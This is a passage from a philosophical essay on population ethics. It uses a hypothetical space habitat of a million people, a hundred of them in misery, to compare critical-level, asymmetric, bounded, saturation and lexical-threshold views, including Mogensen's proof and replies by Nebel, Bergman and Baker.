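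On a critical-level view, adding the habitats is good only if their average welfare, 49.895, is above the critical level. The number of habitats changes only the size of the result. But a critical level is meant to exclude lives that are hardly worth living, and setting it at 50 would put the fortunate settlers in that group. With a low level, such as 10, adding the habitats is still good, as it is on the total view, but it has four-fifths of the value.

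The low level creates another problem. At a level of 10, each person at −1,000 counts as −1,010, so 100 of them count as −101,000. Each person at +1 counts as −9. A world of 11,223 people whose lives are just worth living would then be worse than a world of 100 people in constant misery. Huemer calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and considers it much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, the economists who developed the critical-level view, accept the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

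Another reply is to replace the single critical level with a range. Chappell and colleagues describe a version in which a change is an improvement only if it would be one at every critical level in the range. Adding a life in the middle of the range is then neither better nor worse than not adding it, nor exactly equal. With a range from 0 to 10, the sample habitat has a value somewhere between 39,895,000 and 49,895,000, so building it is an improvement. With a range from 0 to 60, its value falls between −10,105,000 and 49,895,000, so building it is neither better nor worse than not building it, and building a thousand habitats would only widen that range of values.

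Chappell and colleagues think that critical range theory has fewer serious problems than the other rivals to the total view, because it avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. Its drawback is that it cannot rank a world of very happy people above a vast world of people whose lives are barely worth living, and leaves the two unranked.

### The asymmetry about new lives

Many people doubt that there is any reason to create happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". One argument for this view is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone and that, as Broome argued, never existing is worse for nobody.

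Taken strictly, this argument implies that creating people who suffer terribly can be an improvement. Huemer imagines a policy that slightly benefits everyone alive and also creates ten billion people who live in constant agony. The policy is worse for none of the new people, because they would otherwise not have existed. To avoid this implication, defenders allow that a life can be bad for the person who lives it without being worse than never existing. But then it is natural to say that a good life can be good for a person in the same way, which means happy lives count too. The asymmetry accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and philosophers have struggled to find a principled reason for treating them differently.

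Under the asymmetry, each habitat makes things worse by 100,000, as it does under absolute negative utilitarianism. The two views differ once the settlers exist, because someone who accepts the asymmetry can then value making them happier. Curing all the suffering would only raise a habitat's value to 0.

Chappell and colleagues discuss a case almost identical to the sample habitat. They compare an empty world with one where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a very rare disease that makes life not worth living. They think most people would prefer the inhabited world, and that a view on which the empty one is better is perverse. Similarly, participants in surveys by Caviola and colleagues judged that adding a very happy person to a neutral world would improve it. A defender of the view that the empty world is better can reply that nobody there is missing out, and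 that people who prefer the inhabited world may be imagining themselves among its happy majority.

The view has a problem even when no one suffers. Suppose we could build nothing, a habitat where everyone is at +5, or one where a different million people are all at +50. If happy lives add nothing, each habitat is exactly as good as empty space, so the two habitats must be equally good, but surely the one at +50 is better.

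A more careful version treats creating happy people the way a critical range treats lives in the middle of that range. The habitat at +50 is better than the one at +5, but neither is better or worse than having no habitat. The sample habitat is no longer worse than empty space, but it isn't better either. Chappell and colleagues still object because they find it hard to believe that a universe of flourishing people is no better than barren rock. Theories of this kind also tend to have other faults, such as reversing the ranking of two options when a third, worse one becomes available.

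Giving good lives some weight, but less than bad ones, keeps part of the intuition. This amounts to giving suffering a finite extra weight, so the sample habitat is bad only if that weight is more than about 500.

### A limit on what happiness can add

On the total view, a tiny chance of an enormous civilisation can be worth more than the certainty of a wonderful smaller one. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" confined to the solar system, with a hundred billion very happy people at any time and little suffering. Someone for whom value grows in proportion to resources would give this up for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, in which humanity makes excellent use of billions of galaxies, and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction.

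People who find this fanatical may prefer a bounded view, on which the value that good things can add has an upper limit. Such a view also needs a rule for counting suffering, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to the result. Separate aggregation applies a limit to the good, evaluates the bad on its own, and then combines them.

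A simple function illustrates the difference between joint and separate aggregation. Let x units of good be worth 1 − 2^(−x), so that each further unit closes half of the remaining distance to a limit of 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad with 5 units of good and no bad. Joint aggregation subtracts bad from good before applying the function, so the first option has a net 9 units, worth 0.998, and beats the second, worth 0.969. Separate aggregation values good and bad separately before subtracting. If the same function applies to both, the first option is worth 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5, far less than the second. With this method, after the first few units, more good can hardly make up for any bad.

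To apply this to the habitats, let one unit be the happiness in a single sample habitat (49,995,000 on the welfare scale), and let the limit on the value of happiness also be one unit. Each habitat contains 0.002 units of suffering. The happiness in N habitats is worth 1 − 2^(−N), and their suffering subtracts 0.002N if there is no limit on how bad suffering can be.

| Habitats | Joint aggregation | Separate, suffering limited too | Separate, no limit on suffering |
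|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| 100 | just under 1 | 0.871 | 0.800 |
| 500 | just under 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | just under 1 | 0.250 | −1 |

In the last column the value peaks at eight habitats, with nine almost level. The eighth habitat adds about 0.0039 in happiness and 0.002 in suffering, while the ninth adds 0.00195 in happiness and the same 0.002 in suffering. Every later habitat also adds more suffering than happiness. By about 500 habitats the total value has fallen to zero, and the thousand habitats are as bad as the best possible civilisation without suffering would be good. With joint aggregation, the value keeps rising towards 1 but barely increases after the first dozen habitats.

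The figures depend on where the limit lies. A limit a hundred times higher would allow many more habitats before the peak. But if happiness has a limit and suffering has none, building more identical habitats eventually makes things worse, wherever the limit lies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point on a much larger scale. They suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper limit, and that the limits on good and bad are symmetrical. A civilisation spread over all 10²² stars humanity could ever reach would then get almost all the way to the upper limit. But if one part in 10²² of it were bad, that would be a star system's worth of bad, which is at least halfway to the lower limit. Subtracting the bad from the good would leave at most about half of what the civilisation could have achieved. The 500 habitats in the third column are a small version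 of this case, because together they contain one unit of suffering.

This result depends on the size of the civilisation as well as on the proportion of suffering. A proportion that hardly matters in one habitat can make a very large civilisation bad overall, because the bad keeps adding up after the good has reached its limit. Chappell and colleagues describe the same effect in a world of a billion happy people and one miserable person. If the population keeps growing and the proportion stays the same, some versions of the variable-value view imply that this good world eventually becomes bad. Parfit called this kind of result the Absurd Conclusion. Someone who cares above all about how many people suffer may not find it absurd, since the number of miserable people in the habitats grows from 100 to 100,000.

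Joint aggregation avoids this problem but has another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. If happiness and suffering cancel out exactly in a vast civilisation, its value is 0. Adding one sample habitat anywhere would raise that value to 0.499, half the value of the best possible future, while changing almost nothing about the civilisation.

Joint aggregation is also very sensitive to risk if it limits the value of good outcomes but not the disvalue of bad ones. Suppose the thousand habitats have a 99 per cent chance of turning out as planned and a 1 per cent chance of containing as much net suffering as they were meant to contain net happiness. On the total view, the project has an expected value of about 978 units. With joint aggregation, the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one −998, so the expected value is about −9. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that views like this may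 favour extinction.

Limiting suffering as well would avoid that, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find any meaningful lower limit implausible. If happiness and suffering had separate limits, then once a world was bad enough, adding a vast amount of suffering would barely make it worse, and a small amount of happiness would be enough to justify it. They conclude that aggregating the two separately, with no lower limit, is perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, so the last column of the table is the one to take most seriously.

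### Counting everyone else in the universe

In all these sums, the habitats are the whole population. Tarsney and Thomas also considered a background population, meaning everyone who exists whatever the decision-makers choose. They found that as the background grows, the average view behaves more and more like a critical-level view, with the critical level at the background's average welfare.

If N people with average welfare Q join a background of Z people with average welfare c, the overall average changes by N(Q − c) ÷ (N + Z). The numerator is the critical-level formula. When Z is much larger than N, the denominator is nearly the same however many people join, so the numerator determines which option is better.

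About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If they are all counted in the average, a thousand habitats would change it about 990 times as much as one habitat would, whatever the welfare of past people. The average view therefore ranks one habitat and a thousand equally only if everyone else is left out. Once they are included, each new habitat makes things better by almost the same amount if the average welfare of past people is below 49.895, and worse if it is above.

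The background population may be far larger than 10¹¹, because many animals also have welfare. Using assumptions they consider cautious, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. If we weight each mammal by its cortical neurons and lifespan relative to a human's, the mammals still count as much as about 2.3 × 10¹³ humans.

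Most of these animals lived short lives, so Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that their average welfare is close to zero and probably slightly negative. The average view would then agree almost entirely with the total view in practice. If most of the background consists of alien civilisations instead, nobody knows its average welfare.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the effect by comparing two benefits: raising the average welfare of ten billion living people from 1 to 1.5, and creating 10¹⁷ future people at a welfare of 2. On the average view with no background population, creating the future people is worth about twice as much as the benefit to the living. With a background population of 10¹³ at welfare zero, it is worth about 4,000 times as much. With a background of 10²⁰, it is worth about 40 million times as much, which is nearly the same as on the critical-level view.

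The convergence weakens when the expansion is larger than the background. A supercluster full of sample habitats would hold 10²³ people at any one time, more than all the vertebrates that have ever lived, so the average would move close to 49.895 and stay there.

Many supporters of the average view chose it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so they will not welcome this result. If the background population is large enough and its average welfare is zero or below, adding many people at +1 can be better than adding a few at +50. If that average is negative, adding many people whose lives are slightly bad can even be better than adding fewer people whose lives are good.

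People who hold the average view could try to avoid this result by counting only the people their choices might still affect, which leaves out past people and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead people with identical values to work against each other. In their example, two planners hold the average view and act at different times, and each ignores whatever is already past. The earlier planner deliberately creates someone with a life at −1 instead of someone at 0, because the bad life will still lie in the later planner's future and will change what that planner does. Both planners would have preferred an outcome without the bad life. Even with past people and distant aliens left out, much of the present population is background to most decisions.

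Bounded views, which limit how good or bad an outcome can be, change in a similar way. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that total value changes almost in proportion to what humanity adds. A thousand habitats would then be about a thousand times as good or as bad as one.

Whether extra habitats are good or bad depends on how the view handles suffering. With joint aggregation, happiness and suffering shrink in the same proportion, so a new habitat is still an improvement, as on the total view. With separate aggregation and no limit on suffering, the happiness that already exists elsewhere uses up some of the room below the limit on happiness. If the rest of the universe already contained as much happiness as twenty sample habitats, and the limit were as low as in the table, the first new habitat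 would add less than a millionth of a unit in happiness against 0.002 in suffering, so even one would make things worse. With a much higher limit, its happiness might count almost in full. The view then becomes, in effect, a total view with a constant weight on suffering, and a new habitat stops being an improvement when that weight passes 500.

The peak at eight or nine habitats therefore exists only if someone puts the limit on the difference humanity makes and ignores how much value there is elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people who do this can choose one gamble even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

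### Whether identical lives count more than once

So far, this report has described the thousand habitats as exact copies. If they really were, one could ask whether the thousandth adds anything that the first did not. The physicist Adrian Kent raises this question in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He imagines that Alice, a terminally ill young woman, could have her brain scanned and live on as a conscious computer emulation. The same resources could run Alice's good life N times, on separate machines that never interact, or run the lives of N different people once each. Kent extends the example to whole communities emulated over many generations, which is close to the case of identical habitats.

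If each life has the same value wherever it occurs, running N copies of one scan is as good as running N different scans. Copying one scan would take fewer resources than making N scans, so the best plan would be to find one good life and run it everywhere. Many people find that hard to accept. Kent distinguishes replication inferiority, the view that repeating a life adds less than a new life would, from replication futility, the view that repeating it adds nothing. He sees no good reason why it should matter whether the copies run at the same time or one after another.

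Kent assumes that the lives are good, but the sample habitats also contain bad ones. On the total view, if repeated lives count only once, whether happy or miserable, a thousand identical habitats are worth 49,895,000, the same as one. If repeated happy lives count only once but every miserable life counts, the thousand habitats are worth 49,995,000 − 100,000,000 = −50,005,000.

The right sum depends on why repetition matters. Kent considers the possibility that a mind is just a pattern of information processing, so that identical copies share a single set of experiences. In that case, identical agonies would count only once, and so would identical joys. But his other reasons concern happy lives. He finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less interesting than one with a billion different people, and he says he would feel little extra gratitude if someone offered to replicate a year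 of his life. It would also seem unfair to give Alice every life and other people none. These reasons hardly make a second identical case of torture matter less, so someone persuaded by them should probably use the second sum.

Kent argues that the problem remains even though real settlers would not be identical. If a copy of Alice's life differed only by a slightly different shade of red now and then, it could hardly be worth much more than an exact copy. And if there is a limit to how different lives can be, a large enough population must contain some that are nearly the same. Kent is wary of applying this to people alive today, since a measure of how similar lives are could easily become an excuse to treat some groups as worth less. He thinks any sensible measure would plausibly treat all present human lives as entirely distinct. The same seems true of a million people in an ordinary habitat,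 so the calculations still hold.

MacAskill and Tarsney have recently turned the intuition about duplicates into a complete population axiology. According to *The Saturation View*, a life or experience adds less value the more similar ones already exist, and the combined value of near-duplicates approaches a limit. Lives barely worth living can cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences, so no number of them could be better than a varied population of very happy people. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill adds that the total value anyone could achieve has an upper limit, which also removes the fanatical gambles.

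On this view, a thousand habitats with different cultures would add more than a thousand copies of one habitat, so builders would have a reason to encourage variety. *The Reified Referent*, a reply from someone who cares more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness, raises the worry that pursuing variety could also widen the range of bad experiences, at the expense of stability and tranquillity.

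## Testing whether any amount of happiness can outweigh the worst lives

If suffering has a finite weight, however high, some number of happy lives will make up for the 100 people in the sample habitat whose lives are not worth living. Supporters of the lexical threshold view believe that no number will, because some lives are so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it.

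### Omelas and the settlement of space

Many people first meet this idea in Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". Omelas is a city of great joy, but its happiness depends on the misery of one child, who is kept starving and covered in sores in a locked room. If anyone rescued the child, the city's happiness would end that day. All the citizens eventually learn this. Most come to terms with it, but a few leave and never return.

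The citizens of Omelas live in a paradise that depends on one child's suffering. Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider their support for settling space, because he expects a real space civilisation to contain far more suffering for each happy person. Someone might object that the child's misery is certain while the settlers' misery is only a risk. Tomasik answers that the citizens don't want the child to suffer either, but they cannot have their paradise without it, just as settlers cannot eliminate the risk of terrible suffering.

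Whether this argument works depends on why Omelas seems wrong. Some readers think it unfair that one child bears all the suffering, and would not mind if everyone suffered a little for their own greater joy. Others hold the lexical threshold view, that no amount of paradise can outweigh such misery. In 2006, Tomasik thought that worrying so much about one child ignored the scale of everyone else's joy. He now thinks that even vast quantities of intense happiness cannot outweigh extreme suffering.

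*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) offers another explanation, that we sympathise with those who walk away because what the city does to the child is wrong. Walking away doesn't help the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world. If this is the reason, the story supports a rule against using an innocent person to benefit others, which someone can accept without any view on how suffering and happiness add up.

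Mogensen tests this by changing the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the happiness of Omelas no longer depends on her misery, but rescuing her would still involve destroying the city. He finds that his reaction disappears. Jamie Mayerfeld, who considered a similar story by William James, reported that his reaction remained when the suffering was no longer a means to anyone's happiness.

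The typical mistake at this step is to treat horror at Omelas as a judgement about total value. Comparing two versions of the sample habitat can reveal this mistake. In one, the air supply works only while the governors torture 100 inhabitants. In the other, 100 inhabitants have a terrible disease that nobody can cure. The welfare levels are identical, so if the torture seems much worse, the difference must come from something other than the total. The sample habitat is like the version with the disease, so only an objection that still applies to that version can support the lexical threshold view.

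Magnus Vinding thinks Mogensen's test is unfair to the view. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, he points out that the child's misery, though horrific, is far milder than the worst suffering possible, so a supporter could set the threshold at much worse suffering. He adds that destroying a city may be bad for reasons unrelated to whether its happiness outweighs the child's suffering. As with Ord's blissful utopia, he would rather start with nobody in existence and ask whether to create both the happy people and the miserable ones, which is the choice that builders of a habitat face.

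### Mogensen's proof

Mogensen has an argument for the lexical threshold view that does not depend on Omelas, though he does not claim that we should accept the conclusion. It uses five principles, three of which concern comparisons between populations in general:

- **Completeness:** for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X equals or beats Y in value, and Y equals or beats Z, then X equals or beats Z.
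- **Separability:** adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.

The other two concern bad lives. The agony premise is that some number of lives of torture would be worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living. This denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In Tim Mulgan's version, some population of people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of constant agony.

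According to the numbers premise, adding any number of excellent lives to the world makes things worse overall if enough bad lives come with them, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

In the proof, T is one life of torture, 2T is two such lives, and B is one life that is almost worth living. X is everyone who exists anyway, and Y is any group of people with good lives. The sign ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than".

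| Line | In symbols | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T ≽ kB | Suppose, for the sake of argument, that this holds for some number k |
| 2 | 2T ≽ kB + T | Add T to both sides of line 1 (separability) |
| 3 | kB + T ≽ 2kB | Add kB to both sides of line 1 (separability) |
| 4 | 2T ≽ 2kB | Lines 2 and 3 (transitivity) |
| 5 | mT ≽ mkB | Repeat the same steps up to any number m |
| 6 | nB ≻ T, for every n | Line 5 contradicts the agony premise, so line 1 is false for every k (completeness) |
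| 7 | X ≻ X + Y + nB, for some n | The numbers premise |
| 8 | X + Y + nB ≻ X + Y + T | Add X and Y to both sides of line 6 (separability) |
| 9 | X ≻ X + Y + T | Lines 7 and 8 (transitivity) |

The first six lines turn a claim about many lives of torture into a claim about one. If one life of torture were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, then ten billion lives of torture would be no worse than 10¹⁶ slightly bad lives. Someone who thinks ten billion lives of torture are worse than any number of slightly bad lives has to reject this, and so has to accept that one life of torture is also worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of good lives, so a single life of torture can too.

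Let Y be the 999,900 fortunate people in the sample habitat, and suppose that a life at −1,000 counts as a life of torture. The proof then implies that the habitat makes the world worse, even if doctors cured 99 of the 100 people at −1,000. Raising the fortunate from +50 to +5,000 would not change this, nor would adding a trillion more people like them. If doctors cured the last person too, the proof would give no reason to reject the habitat.

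### The price of rejecting each principle

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. He finds separability almost as compelling, because views without it, such as the average view, can make the value of a new habitat depend on people the builders can never affect.

Completeness is easier to give up, since two populations might differ so much that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. But the proof needs completeness only to extend its conclusion from many lives of torture to one. Without it, Mogensen can still show that some number of such lives outweighs any number of good ones. If that number is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, the 100,000 miserable people in a thousand habitats are too few to make building them worse than not building. A supercluster full of sample habitats, with 10¹⁹ miserable people at any one time, has more than enough. Mogensen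 cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, fewer than one person in 10¹⁸ could have such a life.

Mogensen shows, still without assuming completeness, that adding one life of torture along with any number of good lives never produces a world at least as good as the original. Adding even one sample habitat would therefore not be an improvement, though without completeness the resulting world could be "not comparable" to the original rather than "worse".

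Another option is to give up the agony premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. The total view already implies it, since the 100 worst lives add up to −100,000 and 100,001 lives at −1 would be worse. On this view, the sample habitat keeps its value of 49,895,000. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson do not find the conclusion repugnant.

*Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) raises a problem for one defence of the original Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers defend it by saying that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds, perhaps as good as an affluent Westerner's. A life just short of worth living would then be only slightly worse than an affluent Westerner's. Yet on the total view, enough of those lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured for life. The higher a defender of the total view sets the standard for a life worth living, the harder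 this is to accept.

### Measuring welfare in two ranks

The remaining option is to reject the numbers premise, as Nebel does in his version of the total view. He measures each life with two numbers instead of one. The first is for what is important in a life, which might include friendship, knowledge or autonomy, and the second is for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. We add up each number separately across the population. On the simplest rule, we compare the important totals first and use the trivial totals only to break ties.

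A life barely worth living might score (0, 1), an excellent life (1, 50) and a life that is almost worth living (0, −1). No number of lives at (0, −1) can lower the total of the first, more important number, so they never outweigh even one excellent life. The view therefore avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and its reverse.

A life of torture has a negative score in the important rank, so excellent lives can make up for it. The result for the sample habitat depends on the scores.

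| Important score of a fortunate life | Important score of a life of torture | Important total for the habitat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 999,800 | Good |
| 1 | −1,000 | 899,900 | Good |
| 1 | −10,000 | −100 | Bad |
| 0 | −1 | −100 | Bad |

The last row describes a habitat whose fortunate inhabitants have pleasant but trivial lives. No number of them could make up for one life of torture. If their lives are excellent, they belong in the important rank, where we again have to ask how many good lives make up for one terrible life. The tipping point is again 9,999. Using two ranks can protect the habitat from Mogensen's proof, but only if its good lives are excellent rather than pleasant but trivial.

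Under the simplest rule, the tiniest gain in the important rank would justify any loss in the trivial one. Nebel finds this too extreme, so he adds thresholds. A large enough important gain outweighs any trivial loss, while a smaller one outweighs only a proportionally small trivial loss and is not comparable with larger ones. Suppose that an important gain of more than 10 outweighs any trivial loss and that a gain of exactly 10 can make up for a trivial loss of up to 1,000. A gain of 1 would then outweigh a trivial loss of 99 but would not be comparable with a loss of 500. Nebel wants to say that we may cure a vast number of headaches instead of sparing a prisoner a few hours of torture, but not instead of sparing the prisoner a year of it. His rule requires giving up completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, and he has since come to doubt that options can be incomparable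 in this way.

Mogensen thinks the numbers premise may matter most for animals. The world has about 10,000 trillion ants, and many other animals live so briefly and have such simple minds that their lives may be only slightly bad. If enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any good ones, their number could make the present world bad overall. An optimist who rejects the premise can say that no number of such lives outweighs the best human ones.

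Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, objects to ranking some good lives above any number of lesser ones while letting bad lives trade off against one another. Suppose some number of heavenly lives is better than any number of barely good ones, and enough barely good lives can outweigh any given number of barely bad ones. Suppose also that enough barely bad lives are worse than any given number of hellish ones. Then a fixed number of heavenly lives could outweigh any number of hellish lives. If a thousand splendid habitats were enough, for example, they would outweigh any number of other habitats full of people in agony. Baker considers this kind of elitism absurd. Ranking hellish lives separately as well can avoid it, but one way of doing so leads to what he calls the Somber View, which gives its supporters reason to favour extinction.

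### Whether adding up welfare requires a single number line

Aaron Bergman, who defends a lexical threshold, argued in 2025 that it is compatible with adding up welfare. A utilitarian still has to decide what kind of quantity the total is. If welfare works like ordinary numbers, enough small positive amounts will exceed any negative amount. But a total can also be a ranked list, with catastrophic suffering in the top place and everything else below it. Such lists can be added and compared without happiness cancelling the worst suffering.

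Bergman also answers an appeal to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Under this theorem, people whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behave as if they were maximising the average of some ordinary numerical score. One condition, continuity, requires that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who refuses every gamble that includes a chance of torture, whatever the other prize, breaks this condition. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and Bergman argues that nobody could exploit their preferences through a series of trades.

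Bergman is right that summing does not settle whether happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, as Nebel's two-rank totals show. But this only leaves the lexical threshold view open. Such totals could just as easily count the greatest joys in the top rank alongside the worst suffering, and then enough of those joys would outweigh it. Bergman needs a reason to think that no happiness belongs in that rank.

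Bergman's reason is a thought experiment in which a perfectly rational version of you lives through everyone's experiences. This person cares only about their own pleasure and pain and knows exactly what every experience feels like. Because they live every life, the best outcome for them is also the best in total. Would they accept 70 years of the worst torture conceivable in return for any amount of bliss afterwards, even until the end of the universe? Bergman would refuse, and he thinks that if he had accepted, he would look back on the deal as a terrible mistake.

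In the sample habitat's version of the test, one person would live all million lives in a row. If each life lasted 80 years, that would be about 80 million years, 8,000 of them miserable. The test avoids the main problem with Omelas, because nobody uses anyone else. It also favours the habitat, because the person who suffers gets all the happiness too, whereas the 100 people with miserable lives in the real habitat would get none of it.

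Bergman calls the test an intuition pump and does not claim that it proves anything. He anticipates the reply that a perfectly rational person would accept the deal, and says this requires believing that our biases survive a test meant to remove them. But the test idealises only the person in the story, and the reader who predicts that person's choice is still fallible. Readers can picture burning to death much more vividly than a million years of joy beyond anything they have felt. Bergman himself stresses that people in comfort have a poor grasp of extreme pain, and relies on reports from patients with cluster headaches, some of whom have thought of killing themselves to end the pain. These reports are good evidence of how terrible the pain is, but weaker evidence about what could make up for it, since the patients have never experienced the bliss either.

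### Small steps between neighbouring pains

The best-known argument against a threshold starts with a severe pain and makes it slightly milder at each step. In the blog essay *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines one person boiling in water at 200 degrees. It would surely be worse for 100 people to boil at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people at 199.98. If we keep going, transitivity implies that some number of people in mildly uncomfortable water is worse than one person boiling.

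This is an argument for the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, so it threatens the agony premise. One way to resist it is to give up transitivity, but someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original option and three pennies less. The other is to say that at some point cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree outweighs any increase in the number of victims.

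Baker makes a similar argument with a series of lives that contain only pain. The first life is long and agonising, and the last is one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter or slightly less painful than the one before. If some number of the first lives is worse than any number of the last, then somewhere in the series ten billion lives of one kind would be no worse than a single life of the kind before it. Baker finds this incredible, because ten billion lives just short of hellish are surely worse than one hellish life.

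A commenter on the dust-specks essay replied that agony may differ from discomfort in kind. A trillion radio waves cannot knock an electron loose, though one gamma ray can, and a speck of dust activates different nerve fibres from those involved in torture. These facts show only that small discomforts don't combine into agony for anybody. Bentham's Bulldog can accept this and still claim that many small bad experiences are together worse than one terrible one, even if nobody feels their sum.

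Nebel gives a better reply, comparing the series of lives to the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The line between excellent lives and lesser ones can be vague, and common-sense morality often gives great weight to vague distinctions, such as whether a person consented freely. So a sharp break between two neighbouring lives may seem absurd only because nobody can say where it falls. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it could ever be vague whether something is infinitely bad.

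Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that people who reject lexical views have the same problem. If you add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its sorrows, at some point the life stops being worth living. On the total view, any number of lives just before that point is better than any number just after it, although the lives differ by only a second of pain. The parallel weakens the objection to lexical views but does not remove it. On the total view, the lives on either side of that point have almost the same value, so crossing it makes very little difference to the total. At a lexical threshold, a finite amount of happiness can make up for the suffering just before the threshold, but no amount can just after it.

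Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the sample habitat is good. Going from 200 degrees down to, say, 110 in steps of a hundredth of a degree takes 9,000 steps. If the number of people grows a hundredfold at each step, the final group has 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people, far more than could ever live around all the stars humanity might reach. If one small pleasure can make up for one mild discomfort, the argument implies that some number of small pleasures can make up for a person boiling, but that number is too large to help anyone decide what to build. Someone can reject the lexical threshold view and still think that 9,999 good lives are far too few.

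### Small chances of terrible lives

People who expand civilisation never know exactly how many terrible lives they will create, so a view that applies only when outcomes are certain would be of little use to them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical under uncertainty.

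Suppose settlers can spend their budget either on small pleasures for everyone or on a clinic that may save one person from a life of torture. If any chance of success is enough to justify the clinic, they must spend everything on remote possibilities. If only certainty is enough, the priority on preventing torture never applies. A cut-off in between, such as a 1 per cent chance, gives conflicting answers. Two clinics with a 0.6 per cent chance each fall short of it, but together they have about a 1.2 per cent chance of saving at least one person. The settlers should therefore fund neither clinic when they consider each separately, but fund both when they consider them together.

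Nebel answers that the settlers must fund the clinic above the cut-off and may choose either way below it. They have no duty to fund either clinic on its own, but they do have a duty to fund both. He compares this to promising two children a cookie each. Someone who has already eaten one of the cookies has broken the promise, and might do no further wrong by eating the other. This removes the contradiction, but it means that the settlers are always permitted to choose the clinic, however tiny its chance and however much everyone else would lose.

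Bergman prefers the demanding answer and thinks any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering is worth pursuing. On this approach, adding even one happy person to a habitat is a bad gamble unless that person's existence lowers the risk of extreme suffering elsewhere. A less demanding approach treats very small probabilities as zero. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also defends the claim that theories with strict priorities can guide risky choices. But ignoring very small risks one birth at a time would permit a project that is very dangerous as a whole, because an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance at each birth is more likely than not to occur over a billion births.

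### Where the threshold could lie

Supporters have placed the threshold at very different levels of suffering. Mogensen notes that they could set it so low that nobody may ever live a life that bad. The lives of the 100 people at −1,000 might then not be bad enough to reach it, and the habitat could be good, but the view would give hardly any guidance. Vinding suggests a threshold much worse than the misery of the child in Omelas. Bergman discusses cluster headaches as a possible case of suffering that reaches the threshold.

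It also matters whether the threshold applies to whole lives, as in Mogensen's proof, or to experiences, as in Bergman's argument. If no amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of sufficiently terrible pain, curing the 100 may not be enough, because some of the 999,900 people at +50 may have such an hour too. Bergman is unsure how short the pain could be and still be impossible to outweigh. He was once ready to count any duration, but no longer trusts his intuitions about microseconds.

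Another problem arises if many people's suffering can add up to reach the threshold. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay by a friend of Bergman's, imagines a world just below it. One more pain, about as bad as stepping on a Lego brick, would push that world past the threshold, and then no amount of joy for millions of people could justify that pain. Suffering in the distant past might already have pushed our own world past the threshold. If it has, even adding a habitat whose worst problem is stubbed toes would make things worse.

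The essay also argues against a threshold based on how intense one person's suffering is. Such a threshold avoids the problem with the Lego brick, but it implies that the suffering of a billion people just short of extreme suffering counts for less than that of one person who has reached it. Bergman, apparently the author of a reply below the essay, denies that the two states are so close. He compares approaching the threshold to subtracting a third from 1, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on. The result keeps falling but never gets down to 0.2. This explains how someone could take endless steps without crossing a line, but it does not answer the boiling-water argument, which has a finite number of equal steps.

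Bergman more usefully suggests that the happiness needed to make up for suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. On one simple curve of this kind, a life at a fraction s of the threshold requires s ÷ (1 − s) good lives to make up for it. One good life is enough at 50 per cent of the threshold, but 9 are needed at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. The sample habitat's 9,999 good lives for each terrible one would be exactly enough at 99.99 per cent. The formula is only an illustration, but on any curve of this kind the habitat becomes bad before its worst lives reach the threshold.

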